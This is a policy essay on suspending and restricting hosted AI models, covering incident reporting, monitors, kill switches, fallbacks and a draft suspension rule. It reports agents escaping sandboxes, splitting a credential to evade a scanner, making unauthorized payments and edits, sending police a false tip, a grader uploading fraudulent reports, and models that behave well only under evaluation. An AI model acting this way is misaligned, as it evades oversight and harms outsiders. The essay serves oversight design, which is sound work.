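A permit review delays every model, including the safe ones, while an emergency power affects only the models that officials choose to stop. In a hypothetical year with ten major releases, a review that delayed each model by 60 days would lead to 600 lost days of use. An emergency power that suspended two of them for 45 days each would lead to 90.

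However, a day of suspension usually does more harm than a day of delay. Customers can keep using the previous model during a delay, but a suspension can break a product that a hospital or business already depends on, as happened in June to products built on Fable 5.

The delay a permit adds is easiest to justify when an emergency order would come too late. An order would come too late for open-weight models, and for any model that could teach someone to make a biological weapon, since shutting it down would not erase the knowledge. For a hosted model whose likely failures are smaller and reversible, an emergency power with fair procedures is probably enough.

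## Drafting a suspension rule for a general-purpose model

A driverless-vehicle permit sets out where a system may run, how its operator measures its use, what counts as an incident and how to take the system out of service. A rule for suspending a hosted AI model needs the same parts, but the contents of most of them must change.

| Part of the rule | Driverless car | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
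| Domain | Roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours | Abilities, tools, users and types of product |
| Exposure | Miles | Requests, or hours of agent work |
| Incident | Crash, blocked street or work-zone entry | Unauthorized action, or harm in a customer's product |
| Records | The car's sensor data | Logs, some with the provider and some with its customers |
| Stopping | Take passengers somewhere safe and clear the road | Refuse new tasks and end running ones safely |
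| Replacement | Human driver | Older model, another company's model or a person |

### Limits without a map

A map can show where a car may drive, but a chatbot receives questions about medicine, tax and software through the same text box. Limits on a model could instead apply to:

- an ability, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw
- a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system
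- a group of users, such as approved security teams
- a type of product, such as coding agents

Limits on tools are the easiest to enforce, because separate software carries out each action and can block it. Limits on abilities are harder, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. Limits on users require identity checks, and limits on products depend on customers describing their products honestly.

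Saparning defines a deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use. Under that definition, a bookkeeping agent that is given the ability to pay bills becomes a new deployment, even if the model stays the same. This is a sensible test for when a company should have to notify the regulator, because a new tool can add more danger than a small update to the model.

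Written instructions do not reliably restrict a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, while the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and posted the results to GitHub. California makes manufacturers certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. A model similarly needs a block that holds even when the model tries to get around it.

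### Measuring use

A regulator can compare robotaxi fleets by incidents per mile. For general-purpose models, incidents per request is a poor equivalent, because one request can start days of work by an agent. Suppose a chatbot has two incidents in a million one-minute tasks, and an agent has two in 100,000 one-hour tasks. The agent has ten times as many incidents per task but one-sixth as many per hour of work. Incidents per hour is usually the fairer measure for agents, since a longer task gives them more chances to go wrong.

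Even a rate per hour can understate the danger if most of those hours involved work that could never have caused the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. Dividing a few attacks by 481 million transcripts would make the danger look tiny, but a model summarizing a document without internet access couldn't have attacked anyone. The regulator should count only the hours in which an agent had the relevant tool, just as it should use only freeway miles to judge a fault in freeway driving.

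### Finding the incidents

Harm from a model can be harder to trace than a car crash, where the car and its recorder usually stay at the scene, because it often happens in another company's product. The provider sees the model's answers, the customer sees what its software did with them, and the injured person may not know that an AI model was involved. Tracing harm can be slow even inside one company. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI learned of three incidents from June only in August or September.

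One partial solution is to give every agent task a number, like a license plate, that appears in the provider's logs, the customer's logs and any message the agent sends to an outside website. The website's owner could then report the number. The network software should add the number, because an agent that evades other controls might leave it out.

Comparing companies by their published incidents would be unfair. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company published more than how its models behave. Many of the accounts also had too little detail to grade reliably. A regulator needs the same kind of report from every provider before it can compare them.

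The definition of an incident should include unauthorized actions that hurt nobody, just as California's rules cover a car stranded in traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. The takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI agents in 2026 did not clearly fit either category.

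### Why a jailbreak is a weak trigger

A finding is strong evidence of danger only if it turns up much more often in dangerous models than in safe ones. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the finding in a dangerous model divided by its chance in a safe one.

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model gives attackers a serious new ability. The invented figures below show how much each of three possible findings should change that estimate.

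| Finding | Chance if dangerous | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a jailbreak | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| A jailbreak works on most dangerous requests | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| With a jailbreak, the model does harmful tasks that other available models cannot | 60% | 3% | 20 | 69% |

If nearly every model has a jailbreak, a regulator learns almost nothing from finding one and much more from measuring the harm it adds. Testers can measure this by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model, to its competitors and to people using ordinary search engines.

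Whether a model meets the threshold for suspension depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* judges help with biological and chemical weapons partly against the tools available in 2021, while its lowest tier for hacking compares a model with publicly available resources. If a rule compares a model only with today's competitors, each company could release something slightly more dangerous than the last model and call the difference small. A fixed date prevents that, but an emergency order based on 2021 could take one model offline while ten others offered the same help.

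The regulator could use a fixed baseline to set the safeguards that every provider must have, and a comparison with current models to decide whether to suspend one of them. If several models share the same dangerous ability, the regulator should treat them alike, since acting against only one would mostly move attackers to another.

Even a good comparison can miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats the abilities that testers draw out as a minimum, because users may later find better methods or connect the model to better tools.

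### Concealment, silence and failed repairs

The regulator should respond faster to a model that evades its monitors than to one that makes an ordinary mistake, because it relies on those monitors to judge how far the problem extends. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a model's program after spotting a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and joined them again when the program ran. It told the user that it was avoiding the scanner. That disclosure helps investigators afterwards but offers little protection during a long task if nobody is reading the output.

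A company's failure to report an incident is a separate problem. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had revealed it, and that employees had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But similarity makes a report more useful, because a regulator needs to know whether a failure is part of a pattern. A missed reporting deadline should justify closer supervision, and a restriction if the regulator can't judge the danger without the report.

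If a model fails the same way after a repair, that is strong evidence against it, as it is when a driverless car enters another work zone after a fix. The regulator should also ask how the provider made the repair. Training a model to refuse certain requests can leave its ability to give dangerous answers intact, so rewording a request may bring those answers back. A retest that uses only the original wording would miss this.

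### Testing the triggers on the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough incidents in 2026 to try these ideas on real cases. Most happened in tests or internal work, so a rule limited to public products would have missed them.

| Incident | Main reason to act | Narrowest useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data | Broke through an outsider's access controls | Cut similar tests off from the live internet |
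| An OpenAI model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided | Spent someone else's money | Remove access to payments |
| OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki | Scale, and the company's silence | Stop agents from posting to outside sites |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library | Exposed outsiders to an attack | Stop the tests until someone checks their internet connections |
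| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a homicide | Could mislead an investigation | Block submissions to police and emergency sites |

None of these seems to justify shutting down a public model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the group of incidents that includes the false police tip had minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes Claude as telling police, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A tip like that could do serious harm if an officer believed it, so the behavior still warrants a restriction.

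The malicious package shows why the regulator should look beyond a company's first explanation. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. This mismatch explains much of what happened, but Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Fixing the connection would therefore solve only part of the problem. Anthropic also found that Claude had not tried to hide its actions, and considered offensive actions like these unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

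A provider's automated counts are not enough either. Forlini reported that in the hospital-data case, an AI model grading the agent's work marked some answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. On October 6, another OpenAI grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The regulator should be able to have people read a random sample of logs that it chooses.

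### What an order can reach

A provider can stop its own service fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping customers' tasks takes more care, because they may involve payments or hospital records, but a regulator could still require a provider to prove that it can stop those tasks within minutes.

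A regulator should also keep a current list of the cloud companies running each model, or it may accidentally leave a copy online when it suspends the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommended contracts that oblige any partner holding a model's weights to follow the developer's restrictions. It also proposed a direct line of communication between governments and cloud companies, and identity checks on customers who rent a lot of computing power, for example more than 1,000 chips for three months.

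The provider could require any copy on a customer's own machine to have a license that expires daily unless the software renews it. A hospital would probably leave the license check in place, but a criminal with the model's files might remove it.

A suspension order cannot recall open weights. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous open-weight model, which would hinder large-scale use because most large AI services run in big data centers, but someone with enough private hardware could keep running it. The same is true of stolen weights, so a suspension rule for hosted models depends on the provider keeping the weights secure.

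### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into five groups. Each has at least one obvious weakness.

| Group | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | Attackers can open or steal accounts |
| Frequency | Limit requests, actions, users or connected products | One request may be enough to cause harm |
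| Abilities | Filter answers, stop customers retraining the model or limit its autonomy | Harmless work may suffer too |
| Uses | Bar high-stakes products or remove tools | The provider must know what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Products that depend on the model may fail |

Limiting how often customers can send requests makes large-scale misuse harder while leaving the model available. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company allows more requests per hour, and agents that used to stall after a few minutes can work without interruption. Some join a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

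In another scenario, a model begins giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. At 5 a.m., staff conclude that someone or something has hacked the service, and the team leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. A real provider also needs someone on duty with the authority to shut a model down. If alarms go off too often, though, staff may start to ignore them.

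Newer measures can stop a single task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole of a long task, because a series of harmless steps can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the work, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. If a regulator orders the suspension, only the regulator or a person it has approved should be able to lift it.

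### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Suspending an agent partway through a task can do more harm than stopping a chatbot mid-sentence, because the agent might have deleted an old database before finishing the new one, or sent a payment without recording it.

If an agent is attacking something, the provider should block its next action immediately. In less urgent cases, separate software could let the agent finish or reverse its current step, save its records and hand the task to a person, with a limit of perhaps 15 minutes. The faulty agent should not manage its own suspension. In OpenAI's tests, a model dealing with stuck programs issued a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to stop, but the command happened to time out.

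### Keeping dependent products running

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Few products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to become harder as more companies built models into their products, so they recommended that customers in safety-critical fields agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

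An older model is often the quickest replacement for a suspended one, but it may share the same fault. It may also fail on tasks written for the newer model, especially if it can't take in as much text at once. The provider should test the switch with real customers before an emergency, perhaps for an hour every three months. Hospitals should test a fallback that doesn't depend on the same provider.

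Another option is to keep the model available only to approved users, but this is unsafe if attackers can take over those users' accounts. In one of the 2023 scenarios, the company rejects this option for that reason and moves its most critical customers to people or weaker systems.

### How much time an order buys

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. If a hosted model has had a dangerous ability for two months, suspending it may keep that ability from attackers for only about one more month. After three months, suspension may achieve very little. The gap is an average based on benchmark scores, so the regulator should test whether open-weight models have the particular ability.

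A month can still help if software companies use it to fix the flaws the model can find, so the provider should share those flaws with them as soon as the suspension begins.

Substitution matters less when the danger is the model's own misbehavior. If a faulty update causes an agent to delete customers' records, customers who switch to another model are no longer exposed to that fault. The other model might have weaker safeguards or different faults, so the regulator should consider which models customers are likely to switch to.

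### A draft rule for a hosted model

The following rule is an illustration for large providers, and its figures are starting points for argument. A provider would have to meet these conditions while its model is in service:

1. Keep a current list of the model's tools, user groups, product types and cloud hosts, and tell the regulator before adding a high-risk tool.
2. Number every agent task and keep its record of actions for a year.
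3. Report unauthorized actions that affect outsiders or customers within 72 hours of discovering them, or 24 hours if they are continuing. This includes tests and internal use.
4. Show every three months that it can refuse new tasks within five minutes and safely end running ones within 15.
5. Maintain a fallback that critical customers have tested.

The regulator could restrict the model on finding it more likely than not that:

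- the model took similar unauthorized actions in at least two tasks, affecting outsiders or customers
- it gives users a dangerous ability that other available models do not
- it evaded a safety control during real work
- the provider missed a reporting deadline or its repair failed

The regulator could suspend the whole model if there were at least a 10% chance of a death, a severe injury or $10 million in losses before the investigation ended, and no restriction would remove most of that danger. Otherwise, it could suspend a model only if the provider failed to carry out a restriction. The $10 million threshold is far below the $1 billion in two of the drafts now before lawmakers, but this rule would require the regulator to consider milder measures first.

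A jailbreak alone would lead only to a request for information and a test of the added harm. The 10% figure will often be a rough estimate, but stating it makes the regulator's judgment easier to challenge than an undefined "substantial likelihood" would.

The regulator would choose the first of these measures that removes most of the danger:

1. Block particular accounts or patterns of requests.
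2. Limit the number or length of agent tasks.
3. Disable a tool or ability, or return to an earlier version.
4. Bar a type of product.
5. Suspend the model and move critical customers to their fallback.

Each suspension order would take effect immediately and state its reasons, the evidence and the conditions for lifting it. A judge from outside the agency would hear any challenge and decide it within 14 days, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The order would expire after 30 days unless the regulator made a new finding and the judge approved it.

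To return a suspended model to service, the provider would replay the original failures and run a larger set of new cases, some of which the regulator keeps secret. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model when it replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, restored limited access, and had seen no serious evasion several weeks later. But OpenAI chose and graded this test itself. The model's behavior also varied between replays, so one clean run proves little. An outside evaluator should repeat each case several times and record which version of the model was tested.

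### An invented incident

Suppose a provider's model handles bookkeeping for thousands of small companies, and an update makes its agents too persistent. When a company's approval system rejects a large invoice, an agent sometimes pays it in several smaller amounts that need no approval.

By the end of Sunday, agents with access to payments have worked 200,000 hours, and the provider has logged 30 such cases, with an average cost to customers of $20,000 per case. The previous version had two in 400,000 hours, so the rate has risen thirtyfold. At the old rate, the provider would have expected one case in 200,000 hours, and it is practically impossible to get 30 by chance.

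The provider discovers the pattern on Monday morning and reports it that day. At 40,000 hours of work a day, the provider can expect six more cases and $120,000 in losses each day. The regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that losses will reach $10 million during a two-week investigation, so it can restrict the model but not suspend it.

| Cost over 14 days | Wrongful payments | Disruption | Total |
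|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $1,680,000 | $0 | $1,680,000 |
| A person approves every payment | $0 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Return to the previous version | $56,000 | $140,000 | $196,000 |
| Suspend the whole model | $0 | $70,000,000 | $70,000,000 |

The previous version is the cheapest option, and would still be if its true error rate were three times as high. But nobody has yet checked it for other problems, so on Monday afternoon the regulator orders human approval for every payment. About 1,670 agents are working at that moment. If 2% are in the middle of a payment, people must check about 33 unfinished tasks. On Thursday, after the provider has tested the previous version on the 30 invoices and found no new security flaw, the regulator lets that version make payments again.

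The provider then repairs the update. Approval systems reject about 600 invoices a day, so with six wrongful payments, the faulty version failed once in 100 rejections. The previous version failed about once in 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired version is at least that good, the provider needs to run about 9,000 tests without a failure.

At six minutes each, those 9,000 tests take 900 agent-hours, about as much as customers use in half an hour. A robotaxi company could not repeat its road tests so quickly. The tests must use different invoices, though, just as a car's test passes must cover different work zones. Running 300 invoices 30 times each might only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, which is no better than the faulty version's rate.

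After the tests, a tenth of customers use the repaired version for a week and produce about 420 rejected invoices. If the original fault remained, it would have only a 1.5% chance of going undetected. The provider can then restore the new version for everyone and keep a separate program that checks for split payments.

### Where the rule fails

The result would be much worse if the bookkeeping model had open weights. The regulator couldn't stop private copies, and it might not learn about the 30 cases, because no provider would have all the logs.

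Suspension also comes too late for irreversible harm, such as teaching someone to build a biological weapon, so a regulator needs strong evidence about that kind of danger before release.

Gradual harm would be hard to detect. A model that slightly changed millions of people's political opinions might leave no single incident to report or reproduce. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release.

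A model might also recognize the return test. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a deceptive system could behave well under evaluation and change afterwards. In that case, 9,000 clean results would be weak evidence of how the model would handle real invoices. The staged return and the separate payment checks provide some protection, because neither depends on the model mistaking a test for real work.

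The regulator still relies mainly on the provider for evidence. If the provider had kept the 30 cases secret, each customer might have blamed its own bookkeeper, and the regulator would have had no pattern to investigate. Random checks of the logs and protection for employees who report problems would make such cases harder to hide, but a small regulator could still miss them.
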